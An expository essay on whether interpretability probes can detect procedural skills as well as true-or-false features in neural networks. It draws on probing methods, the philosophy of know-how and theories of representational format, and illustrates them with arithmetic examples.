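# Whether interpretability probes detect procedural knowledge as well as truth-valued features

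## Probes and the knowledge they are used to find

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to read off what the network represents. The best-known probes detect things that are either true or false, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a square on a game board is occupied. Much of what neural networks do looks more like a skill, such as translating, adding or planning a route. Whether probes can also detect skills depends on what a probe measures and on what is present inside a network while it performs a task.

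### Activations and weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its *activation*, which varies with the input. A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens, and it computes an activation, often thousands of numbers long, at every layer for every token.

The *weights* are the numbers that determine how one activation becomes the next. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they don't change with the input. Suppose a layer receives the activation (3, 1), and one of its units has the weights 2 and −4. The unit computes 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2 and passes the result on, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares weights to the instructions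 of a computer program, which stay the same as it runs, and activations to the contents of its memory, which change.

### How a linear probe works

Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A researcher picks a property and collects inputs, labelling each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it lacks it. The researcher then runs the network on every input and records the activation *h* at one layer, leaving the network's weights alone. The probe has numbers of its own: a list *w* as long as *h*, and a single number *b*. Its prediction is

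*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The product *w*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps the total score to between 0 and 1, so *p* serves as the probability that the input has the property. A positive score gives a *p* above 0.5. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for an input labelled 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for an input labelled 0. Researchers then test the probe on inputs held out from training, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit its training inputs without finding anything general.

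A layer with only two numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a network adds pairs of digits, and the property is whether the sum is at least ten, so that there is a one to carry. The activations below are invented, and the scores come from a probe with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1.

| Input | Activation *h* | Label | Score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 + 1 | (2, 4) | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
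| 7 + 8 | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 9 + 6 | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 5 + 8 (held out) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

No cut-off on either number alone sorts the four training points, so the probe must combine the two. It starts at *w* = (0, 0) and *b* = 0, where every prediction is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. One full step down the slope of the summed loss moves *w* to (1, −2), which classifies three points correctly but misclassifies 9 + 6. Further steps tilt the dividing line until it separates all four points. The values in the table do this with an average loss of 0.15, and the held-out point also falls on the correct side.

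Such a probe measures how easily a linear boundary can pick out the information, which is different from whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio found that probes do better at deeper layers, even though no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, a probe for the photograph's category was wrong 99% of the time on the raw input but 31% of the time near the output, because the layers in between had rearranged the information into a form the probe could use more easily.

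Keeping a probe simple makes it less likely to learn the skill it is meant to detect. If the digits 7 and 8 are both readable from an activation, a large enough probe could learn to multiply them even if the model cannot. Researchers use control tasks to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from what the probe itself has learned.

### Decoding and use

A probe that predicts its label well has *decoded* the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the procedure, because the probe is trained after the network is finished and scored without reference to the task the network was trained on. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples,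 but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect information a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present tense with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on a network trained with varied tenses reached 82.4%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word representations used to start training. In a related experiment, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60% when the same type of network started from random representations.

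To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it and watch the output. Changing an activation or a weight during a run is called an *intervention*. One kind of intervention erases the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on from every activation, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-number example, deleting the direction (2, −1) drops the four training points onto a single line in the order carry, no carry, carry, no carry, so a single cut can no longer separate them.

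Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their probe identified whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Erasing that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. So BERT relied on part of speech but apparently not on phrase boundaries just before its final prediction step, where the erasure took place, though a probe could detect both. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

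*Activation patching* replaces an activation instead of erasing part of it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts. The researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the stored one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that activation carries something that makes the model answer the two prompts differently. The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model keeps track of the language, but would reveal little about the landmark.

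A patch that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents the method to non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason for caution. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B both have the right value. If both have the wrong value, patching the right value into A alone has no effect, even though A matters. Putting a wrong value into A during a working run reveals its role, because the run then fails. Patching a right value into a failing run tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and patching a wrong value into a working run tests whether it is *necessary*.

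### A fact and a skill

Most probes are used to find *propositions*, which are what declarative sentences state and can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes belief and desire as attitudes to propositions, and argues that explaining AI systems means finding attitudes of this general kind in them. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 = 56 has such an attitude, and it is correct because the proposition is true.

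Being able to multiply is different from knowing multiplication facts. It lets a person work out 983 × 43 without having seen the problem before, and they show the ability by using it. A multiplication can go wrong, but the ability itself is neither true nor false. Knowledge that someone exercises in performing a task is called *procedural knowledge*, know-how or skill. Philosophers disagree about whether it reduces to knowledge of propositions, but in practice one can be present without the other. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small language model's working for 983 × 43. The model split the problem into six smaller products and got all six right, including 9 × 4 = 36 with the correct number of zeros. It then added them incorrectly, getting 43,992 instead of 42,269. It scored zero on multi-digit multiplication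 overall. The model had the facts and much of the procedure, but it lacked the addition needed to combine the products.

Chalmers suggests that a belief that is active at the moment would show up in a network's activations, but a standing belief, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would have to be stored in the weights. Both factual and procedural knowledge are therefore in the weights when the network isn't using them. Recalling a fact can bring something true or false into the activations, whereas carrying out a procedure brings in its inputs and outputs, but not necessarily the procedure itself.

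### What detecting a procedure can mean

The claim that a probe has detected a procedure can mean three things, and long multiplication keeps them apart. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the method out column by column, starting from the units. If *s* is the sum of the digit products that belong to a column and *r* is the carry coming in, then

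digit = (*s* + *r*) mod 10, and next carry = ⌊(*s* + *r*) / 10⌋,

where "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the brackets round down. For 12 × 34 the units column has 2 × 4 = 8, so the network should write 8 and carry 0. The tens column has 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10: write 0, carry 1. The hundreds column has 1 × 3, plus the carried 1, which makes 4. The answer is 408.

*Task identity* is which procedure the network is carrying out on the current input, here multiplying rather than adding. A probe for it needs activations from both kinds of problem, labelled by kind. If the probe succeeds, that is only weak evidence that the network can multiply well. The activations of a network that multiplies badly may distinguish the two tasks just as clearly, if only because the input contains a multiplication sign.

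*Intermediate quantities* are the values a network computes on the way to its output, such as the 10 in the tens column or the 1 it carries. Probing for these gives more evidence of competence. Bai and colleagues compared two small networks on products of four-digit numbers. The network trained on worked solutions, whose steps were gradually removed during training, got every product right, while the one trained only on problems and answers got fewer than 1% right. A linear probe for the column total *s* + *r* made much smaller errors on the network that could multiply. When Bai and colleagues then added a training signal that pushed a network to make a running total readable, the network learned to multiply without worked solutions.

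Patching can show that a network uses such a quantity. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a small network of six processing blocks on the same task and found the carry laid out as an angle around a ring in its activations. They paired problems that had the same column sum but different carries, and copied an activation from one problem into the other. For example, with a column sum of 23, replacing a carry of 10 with a carry of 5 should change the written digit from 3 to 8. In one middle column, the digit changed as expected in 46% of cases when they patched after the third block, and in 84% after the fifth. The same patch worked only partly in some other columns. Because the column sums matched, the test cannot show whether the activation held the carry or the total *s* + *r*.

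The *transformation rule* is the mapping that turns one intermediate quantity into the next, in this case the pair of formulas above. The rule is stored in the weights, and activations show only its inputs and outputs on the examples someone ran. A rule that turns 3 into 8 could be "add 5" or "double and add 2". More inputs narrow the choice, and interventions narrow it further by supplying values that ordinary inputs would not produce, but these still provide only examples of what the rule does. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, where patching located the carry but did not show how the network computes it. Reading the rule from the weights alone does not work either. As Olah points out, an instruction like *y* = *x* + 5 is meaningless until one knows what *x* and *y* stand for, so researchers have to identify the intermediate quantities first.

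A probe on activations can therefore find task identity and intermediate quantities directly, but finding the transformation rule takes further work on the weights or many interventions. Experiments on game-playing networks, robots, arithmetic and language models have all led to claims that a procedure was found. Judging each claim requires identifying which of these three the experiment found.

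## Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing facts. *Intellectualists* think it is, while *anti-intellectualists* think skill is a different sort of knowledge. The answer affects what researchers could find with a *truth probe*, which they train to predict whether a statement is true or false. If knowing how to carry in addition amounts to knowing some fact about carrying, a truth probe could in principle detect it. Otherwise, researchers would need to train a probe on labels other than "true" and "false".

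### Ryle's regress

The modern debate starts with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) attacked the intellectualist view that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers some proposition about how to do it. He imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises and recites them but still plays badly. An intellectualist might answer that the weak player has learnt them only by rote, and would play well if he attended to the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replied that a weak player probably won't think of the right maxim in time, and if he does, he may not see how it applies to the position. Applying a maxim takes skill, and so would applying a further maxim about how to apply it.

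Ryle turned this into a general argument, which he repeated in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version from three premises:

1. Anyone who does something employs their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

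Suppose a woman adds two numbers. She employs her knowledge of how to add, which by the second premise is knowledge of some proposition *p*, so she must contemplate *p*. Contemplating *p* is also something she does, so she must employ her knowledge of how to contemplate *p*. That is knowledge of another proposition *q*, which she must contemplate as well, and so on. She would need infinitely many acts of contemplation before she could add the numbers. People can add, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

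His critics usually reject one of the other premises. The first seems to hold only for intentional actions, since a clown who tumbles on purpose employs knowledge of how to tumble and someone who trips does not. But contemplating a proposition need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to think about it. Carl Ginet (1975) objected to the third premise, arguing that a person leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without putting that knowledge into words, even silently.

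Ryle's regress argument can be made without assuming that people must contemplate a fact before using it. It then assumes only that using factual knowledge takes know-how. For an intellectualist, that know-how is more factual knowledge, so the regress returns. Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, replied that this would be as much a problem for Ryle, because if using factual knowledge takes further know-how, using know-how should too. Intellectualists also deny that an agent must select factual knowledge and apply it before it can guide action.

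The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that by "knowledge-that" Ryle meant considering instructions in order to guide one's actions. His regress argument is effective against the view that knowing how requires this, but much weaker against the view that a proposition guides behaviour automatically, without anyone considering it.

Part of the argument applies to neural networks. Ryle borrowed a story from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who accepts an argument's premises but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him another statement, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", which he also accepts without drawing the conclusion. Adding more such statements will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one statement from others. Similarly, a network could represent the rule for carrying a digit when adding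 numbers as a statement in its activations, but its weights would still have to apply that statement to produce the carried digit. If they did so by retrieving a second statement, they would then have to apply that one. So any network must apply at least one transformation rule that it does not represent as a statement. This leaves open how many of its other rules it represents as statements.

### Knowing a way to do it

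Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001), partly on linguistic grounds. English speakers say that someone knows how, where, who or why, and a natural analysis of all these phrases is that the person knows the answer to a question. Knowing where the station is means knowing, of some place, that the station is there. In the same way, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride one. In symbols, with K for "Hannah knows that":

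∃*w* K(*w* is a way for Hannah to ride a bicycle).

The order of the symbols matters, as an example in *A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang, 2015) shows. Two illnesses cause the same symptom, and the treatment for one might kill a patient who has the other. A doctor who sees only the symptom knows that some treatment would work, but she does not know how to cure the patient, because there is no treatment that she knows would work.

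Wang also gives two reasons not to equate know-how with ability. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, though she can't play now. Someone who won the lottery was able to win but didn't know how to. In Wang's own logic, an agent knows how to reach a goal from a given starting condition if there is one sequence of actions that always reaches the goal from every state meeting that condition. Although this definition doesn't include knowing that anything is the case, it relies on a map of which action leads from which state to which, and the map represents what the agent knows about her own actions. Each link in the map could be true or false.

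The main objection to Stanley and Williamson is that a person can know the right proposition and still lack the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows that the way she pointed out is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink if he tried it.

Stanley and Williamson had already answered this by requiring Hannah to know her fact about cycling in a particular way. In the wording that *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes, she "entertains this proposition under a practical mode of presentation". A *mode of presentation* is a way of thinking about something. Someone can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star, and may know a fact about it under one description without knowing it under the other. The beginner at the pool thinks of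 the stroke as something he has seen, so he does not meet the condition.

### Whether the practical mode brings skill back in

John Koethe (2002) worried that if thinking of a stroke practically just means being able to swim it, the swimmer's skill comes from the mode of presentation and the proposition explains very little. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, concluded that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that practical modes cannot solve the problem of the beginner who knows the fact but can't swim.

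Stanley later tried to do without them. He suggested that the instructor's "could" means only that the beginner could swim that way after training, whereas know-how requires knowing a way that he can swim in his present physical state. Ephraim Glick's counterexample is Mary, a good swimmer who loses her memory of how to swim, though her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. She now knows the fact Stanley required, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

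Carlotta Pavese (2015) offered a more informative account, modelling practical modes of presentation on computer programs. Two programs can always give the same product but break the task down differently, one using repeated addition and the other working column by column. On this account, a system represents multiplication practically if it breaks the task into instructions, and ways of combining them, that it can already carry out. The very small language model that got all six partial products of 983 × 43 right and then added them wrongly would fail this test at the last step.

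Pavese's account explains a complex skill by simpler ones rather than just naming it. It still presupposes some skill, because a system can represent a task practically only if it can execute the elementary operations. The system executes these without further instructions, which stops Ryle's regress. But knowing the proposition then accounts for the skill only when combined with a set of abilities. Neil Levy and Ellen Fridland think the account needs further revision, arguing that the representations controlling skilled movement are not conceptual at all. Pavese has since allowed for nonconceptual practical representations.

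The swimmer and the beginner know the same true proposition but represent it differently. A truth probe's label of "true" or "false" is the same for both.

### Amnesia and production rules

Psychologists found evidence that people can learn a skill without retaining the facts associated with it. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) asked patients with amnesia and matched controls to read groups of words printed in mirror image. Everyone practised on three days and returned about three months later. Some word groups recurred, and others were new each time. On the new words, the patients sped up at about the same rate as the controls and kept the improvement when they returned. Having seen the recurring words before helped the controls more than the patients. Many patients did not remember having practised. Cohen and Squire concluded that amnesia spares knowledge of procedures but damages knowledge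 of facts, and they used Ryle's terms, "knowing how" and "knowing that", for the two.

This is good evidence that the brain stores the skill separately from memories of the words and the sessions. It is weaker evidence against intellectualism, because the facts the patients lost were not facts about how to read mirror writing. An intellectualist can say the patients learnt, about some method, that it was a way to read mirror writing, but could not put this into words. Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer (2013) pointed out that patients with amnesia need someone to tell them the task before they can show the skill, so they always use some factual knowledge. But if people can have factual knowledge that they cannot state or recognise, then showing them statements is a poor way to look for it. Truth probes depend on the same method, because researchers train them on a network's activations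 while it processes statements.

John Anderson (1983) built the distinction into a theory of how the mind works. In *The Architecture of Cognition*, facts sit in one memory and *production rules* in another. A production rule has a condition and an action. One for addition might be:

IF the goal is to add a column and the column's total is 13, THEN write 3 and set the goal of carrying 1.

When the contents of working memory match a rule's condition, the rule carries out its action, which may change working memory. A beginner starts with facts, such as a teacher's instructions, and general-purpose rules interpret them one at a time. Practice then compiles the instructions into specific production rules, which work without retrieving the instructions. The beginner's facts need something to apply them, as Ryle said, but the system's machinery runs the production rules directly.

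Working memory in this theory loosely resembles a network's activations, and the production rules loosely resemble its weights, although a trained network's weights may not divide into separate rules. A production rule also differs from a fact because it has *directive content*, which specifies something to do. A system can carry out the rule or fail to, but the rule is neither true nor false.

### Tacit knowledge

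A system can behave as though it follows a rule that appears nowhere inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard example in *Brainstorms* (1978). A chess programmer told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but no line of the program contained such a rule. Dennett later called knowledge *tacit* when it consists in what a system is built to do rather than in anything it represents explicitly. He argued that every system must have some tacit knowledge, because explicit representations are useless to a system that cannot already use them.

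The trouble is that too many rules fit the same behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might go by pointy and floppy ears, or by slitted and round pupils, and on ordinary pictures both rules would give the same answers. The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) proposed conditions for saying that a system tacitly knows one rule in particular. Budding illustrates them with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

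- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several inputs follow the same pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must produce the outputs for all of them. One mechanism should handle every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another every such sentence about the Brandenburg Gate.
- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that sets off the right mechanism.

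The argument depends mostly on causal systematicity, which interventions can test. If one mechanism handles the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change the network's response to every sentence about the tower's location, but not to sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. If the network had memorised each sentence separately, a change would affect only one sentence.

Dennett's chess program could pass or fail this test, depending on how it worked. Suppose it scored each position partly by how many squares its pieces could reach. A queen reaches many squares, so the program would bring it out early, and removing that part of the score could stop the early queen moves in every opening. Those moves would then have a common mechanism, but searching for a rule about queens would not find it, because the mechanism is about mobility. If the moves came instead from dozens of separately stored openings,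 there would be no common mechanism to remove.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the third condition. A network's activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two uses may share no property that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that activations for similar meanings need only lie close together. Her evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who located activations that mattered when a language model recalled a fact, then edited nearby weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, which is roughly what causal systematicity requires.

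Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise or spilled over into other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing other places in the model worked about as well, so the method for locating a fact may not find the mechanism behind it. Budding's example also concerns recalling facts. For a skill such as carrying, the equivalent result would be that changing one mechanism altered the carry in every sum where the rule applies. Davies's conditions do not require that an observer be able to name what such a mechanism means, and a researcher who could not name it would not know what to label for a probe.

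### Instrumental knowledge in language models

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) say that a language model has *instrumental knowledge* if it responds successfully to a wide enough range of prompts. They contrast this with *worldly knowledge*, which draws on an internal model of objects, places and people. A translation system could have a lot of instrumental knowledge and very little worldly knowledge if it had learnt how words and phrases correspond across languages without representing what they describe.

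Yildirim and Paul suggest that instrumental knowledge may come from inferring the structure of a task and using it to predict the next word. For example, a model can infer from "TL;DR" that a summary comes next, and from a sentence followed by its French version that the task is translation. They asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. The model correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten runs. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere in eight runs out of ten. They suggest that the model may have inferred that the task was to compare two phrases and then relied on how often such phrases occur. Two prompts cannot establish this, but they show that success on one wording need not come from an understanding of how objects balance.

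Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge by abilities, so it is closer to Ryle's know-how than to Stanley and Williamson's. The structure they think a model infers is mainly the task identity discussed in the previous section.

### What a truth probe would find

Suppose researchers write many statements about addition, half of them true ("When a column adds up to 13, write 3 and carry 1") and half false ("When a column adds up to 13, write 1 and carry 3"). They train and test a truth probe on a language model's activations as the model reads these statements, then apply the same probe while it does sums. The philosophical positions lead to different expectations about both stages, although none of these philosophers proposed this experiment.

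If knowing how to add were simply knowing facts about ways of adding, the truth probe should do well on statements of those facts when the model can add and badly when it cannot. Stanley and Williamson's full view makes a weaker prediction. A model that adds well should represent the relevant facts, but so might a model that has only read about addition, like the beginner who has only watched a swimmer. The probe could therefore give the same results for both models. Finding the practical mode of presentation would require identifying what differs between them, and Pavese's account suggests looking at the steps each model can execute.

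Ryle would expect the probe's score on statements to be weak evidence of skill. A model could represent every statement correctly and still add badly, just as a weak chess player can recite maxims and still lose. Researchers have measured gaps of this kind in language models. A skilled model also need not represent the rule as a statement, which the probe could detect, while it does a sum. Ryle compared intelligence in action to tidiness, which does not require an extra piece of furniture in the room. A probe for intermediate quantities, such as the carries, could still succeed.

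According to Anderson's theory, the outcome depends on the stage of learning. A system that learns from instructions should first represent them as facts and later work without retrieving them, so the truth probe's signal during sums could fade as the system improves. A network trained only on problems and answers may never have gone through the earlier stage. In either case, the rule the system ends up using has directive content, so there is no reason to expect a probe trained to tell true from false to respond to it.

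On Yildirim and Paul's account, a probe for task identity should distinguish addition from subtraction, regardless of the truth probe's results. A model could have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense even if a truth probe detected nothing while the model did the sums. The evidence for that knowledge would come from intervening on the mechanism that carries, which should change the answers only to sums that need a carry.

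## Kinds of representation

To train a probe on labels other than "true" and "false", researchers need some idea of what else a network could represent. A list such as "propositional, sensorimotor, image-like" mixes two classifications. "Sensorimotor" describes what a representation does, which is to connect perception with movement. "Image-like" describes how its parts fit together, which philosophers call its *format*. "Propositional" can mean that a representation is true or false, or that its parts fit together like the words of a sentence.

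A representation's function can vary independently of its format. "The door is shut" and "Shut the door" are both sentences, but only the first can be true. A photograph of a house and an architect's blueprint are both image-like, but the photograph shows how the house is, while the blueprint may specify where the builder should put a wall.

### Describing and directing

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, follows the philosopher Patrick Butlin in distinguishing *descriptive content* from *directive content*. Descriptive content concerns how things are and can be true or false. Directive content, like that of Anderson's production rules, concerns what to do. The two differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If a door is open, someone who believes it is shut should change the belief, but someone told to shut it should shut the door.

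Some representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. Ruth Millikan (1995) called them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. An animal's alarm call, for example, might both report a predator and direct other animals to run. When a network adds 27 and 15, its representation of the carried 1 might also do both. It would indicate that the units reached ten, which is true or false, and increase the tens digit by one. A probe trained on the label "did the units reach ten?" could detect this state because of what it describes, even if its main function is to direct the next step. Probes trained on true-or-false labels can therefore detect states that do more than describe.

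### Triggers and directive representations

Many states shape what a system does without representing anything. A heartbeat distributes oxygen around the body, but the philosopher Carolyn Price (2001) remarked that it would be unnatural to think of it as an order to the blood. Ward calls such a state a *trigger*, meaning that it reliably brings about one specific behaviour. Another example is a motor neuron in the spinal cord, whose firing makes a muscle contract. Ward asks what more a directive state must do to count as a representation, which extends a question William Ramsey (2007) asked about descriptive states. Ramsey argued that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it, since the immune system responds reliably to infections without representing them.

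Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could produce that outcome through different behaviours. Her main example is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area that prepares movements. When the state occurs, the monkey grasps an object, but the fingers it uses and the path of its hand depend on the object's shape and where the hand started. Describing the state as a representation of grasping explains why the result stays the same while the movements vary. A motor neuron, by contrast, has only one way to make its muscle contract, so a plain causal explanation covers everything it does.

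Ward calls a state "specific", roughly, when fine changes to it produce fine changes in the outcome. Cerebellar states that keep a person balanced also contribute to throwing a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because people need balance for all sorts of actions. The different behaviours need only be possible, so a state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger.

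Another tradition links directive content to a fixed response. In David Lewis's (1969) signalling games, a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. Several philosophers hold that the signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a report if the response varies with circumstances. Ward answers that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. A fixed response is not enough to make something a representation, because the heartbeat would then count as one.

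Under Ward's criterion, the production rule for a column that totals 13 would count as a trigger, even though it is worded like an instruction, because it leads to the same action every time it applies. The goal of adding a column can lead to writing any digit, depending on the numbers, so it could be a directive representation. If so, much of a skill may consist of triggers, and a search for directive representations would find the goal but miss most of the rules.

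The carried 1 is harder to classify. It turns a 3 into a 4 in one sum and a 9 into a 0 in another, so it seems to achieve one outcome, the right digit, through different behaviours. But both changes are also instances of a single behaviour, adding one. Ward recognises that her criterion depends on how finely one divides behaviours. If a heart beating 80 times a minute counted as behaving differently from one beating 90 times a minute, the heart would pass the test. She sketches two replies. The explanation researchers want could settle which differences matter, although the same state might then be a representation for one purpose and not for another. Alternatively, two behaviours could count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. To apply this second reply to a network, researchers would examine the mechanism that receives the carry. If it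 performs the same addition every time, the carried 1 is a trigger on its directive side, whatever it also describes.

Interventions can test more directly whether a representation of task identity meets the criterion. Suppose researchers copy an activation from a run in which a language model translates English words into French, and insert it into runs on many other English words. A directive representation would produce the correct French word for each input, whereas a trigger would produce the same output each time. Some *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to another run, behave roughly like directive representations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a proposal by Williams that these vectors share some features of intentions.

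### Format as a set of possible operations

Two systems can represent the same facts but differ in what they can easily do with them. In baboon troops, families are ranked, and each female also has a rank within her family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2009) suggested that female baboons represent these ranks in something like a tree diagram. If one female rises in the tree, all her relations to the others change at once. A baboon that used a list of sentences such as "X outranks Y" would have to update many of them separately.

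Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, use this example to show why an explanation needs more than content and *vehicles*, the physical states that carry the content. They define a format by the transformations a system can apply to its vehicles. Two kinds of constraint determine these transformations. *Inner constraints* limit the values each vehicle can take, and *outer constraints* are the ways one vehicle's value restricts another's. They compare distinguishing formats to sorting toy action figures by which joints move, whether they move smoothly or in jerks, and whether moving one leg also moves the other.

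Physical differences count toward a representation's format only if the rest of the system responds to them. The voltages in a digital computer vary continuously, but the circuits that receive them distinguish only two ranges, 0 and 1. Someone with a voltmeter could measure far more values than the computer uses, but would be wrong to conclude that its format is continuous.

Resemblance to a familiar public representation, such as a map, is a poor guide to the format of an internal one. *Place cells* are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and neuroscientists often describe them as part of a "cognitive map". Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo point out that neighbouring cells do not correspond to neighbouring places. Activity in one cell also makes activity in certain others more or less likely, which has no counterpart on a printed map, and the same system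 seems to support non-spatial tasks. They describe its format as a partly connected array whose elements influence one another probabilistically.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people need a sentence-like format to combine thoughts in indefinitely many ways. Neural networks mostly lack such a format, they said, and so cannot explain human thought. In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani side with critics who replied that other formats might also let people combine thoughts this way. Later experiments suggest that networks can approximate this ability without explicit symbols and rules. A truth probe that works on a network is therefore no evidence that the network contains anything sentence-like.

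### Why a probe cannot establish format

If a representation's format depends on the operations the system itself performs, a probe alone cannot reveal it, because the probe performs its own operation. For example, two networks might read descriptions of roads with three towns and answer questions about distances. For towns at kilometres 0, 3 and 7, the *position network* holds the activation (0, 3, 7) and subtracts one position from another to get a distance. The *distance network* holds (3, 4, 7), the distances from the first town to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third, and looks up the one it needs.

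A linear probe trained to read the second town's position will succeed perfectly on both networks. That position is the second number in the position network and the first in the distance network. A researcher could draw an accurate map of the road from either network's results, but only the position network works with anything like a map.

An intervention can distinguish the two networks. Raising the 3 to a 4 in the position network moves the second town, so the network now gives distances of 4, 3 and 7, which are still consistent. The same change in the distance network gives 4, 4 and 7, which are impossible for towns on a straight road. The position network behaves like Camp's tree, where one change updates every relation, while the distance network behaves like a list of sentences.

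This conclusion depends on the theory of format. Some philosophers define format by how vehicles map onto contents, so that a representation is map-like if its structure mirrors what it represents. On their view, a probe's result would be stronger evidence about format, because a probe can establish such a mapping. But the distance network also mirrors the road, though in a different way, and the mapping alone does not explain why the two networks respond differently to the same change.

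### How many formats does a transformer have?

Most language models are *transformers*. In each layer, a step called *attention* passes information between the tokens' activations, and another step processes each activation separately. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that such a network contains several kinds of vehicle and several formats, and that researchers should distinguish what its weights represent from what its activations represent.

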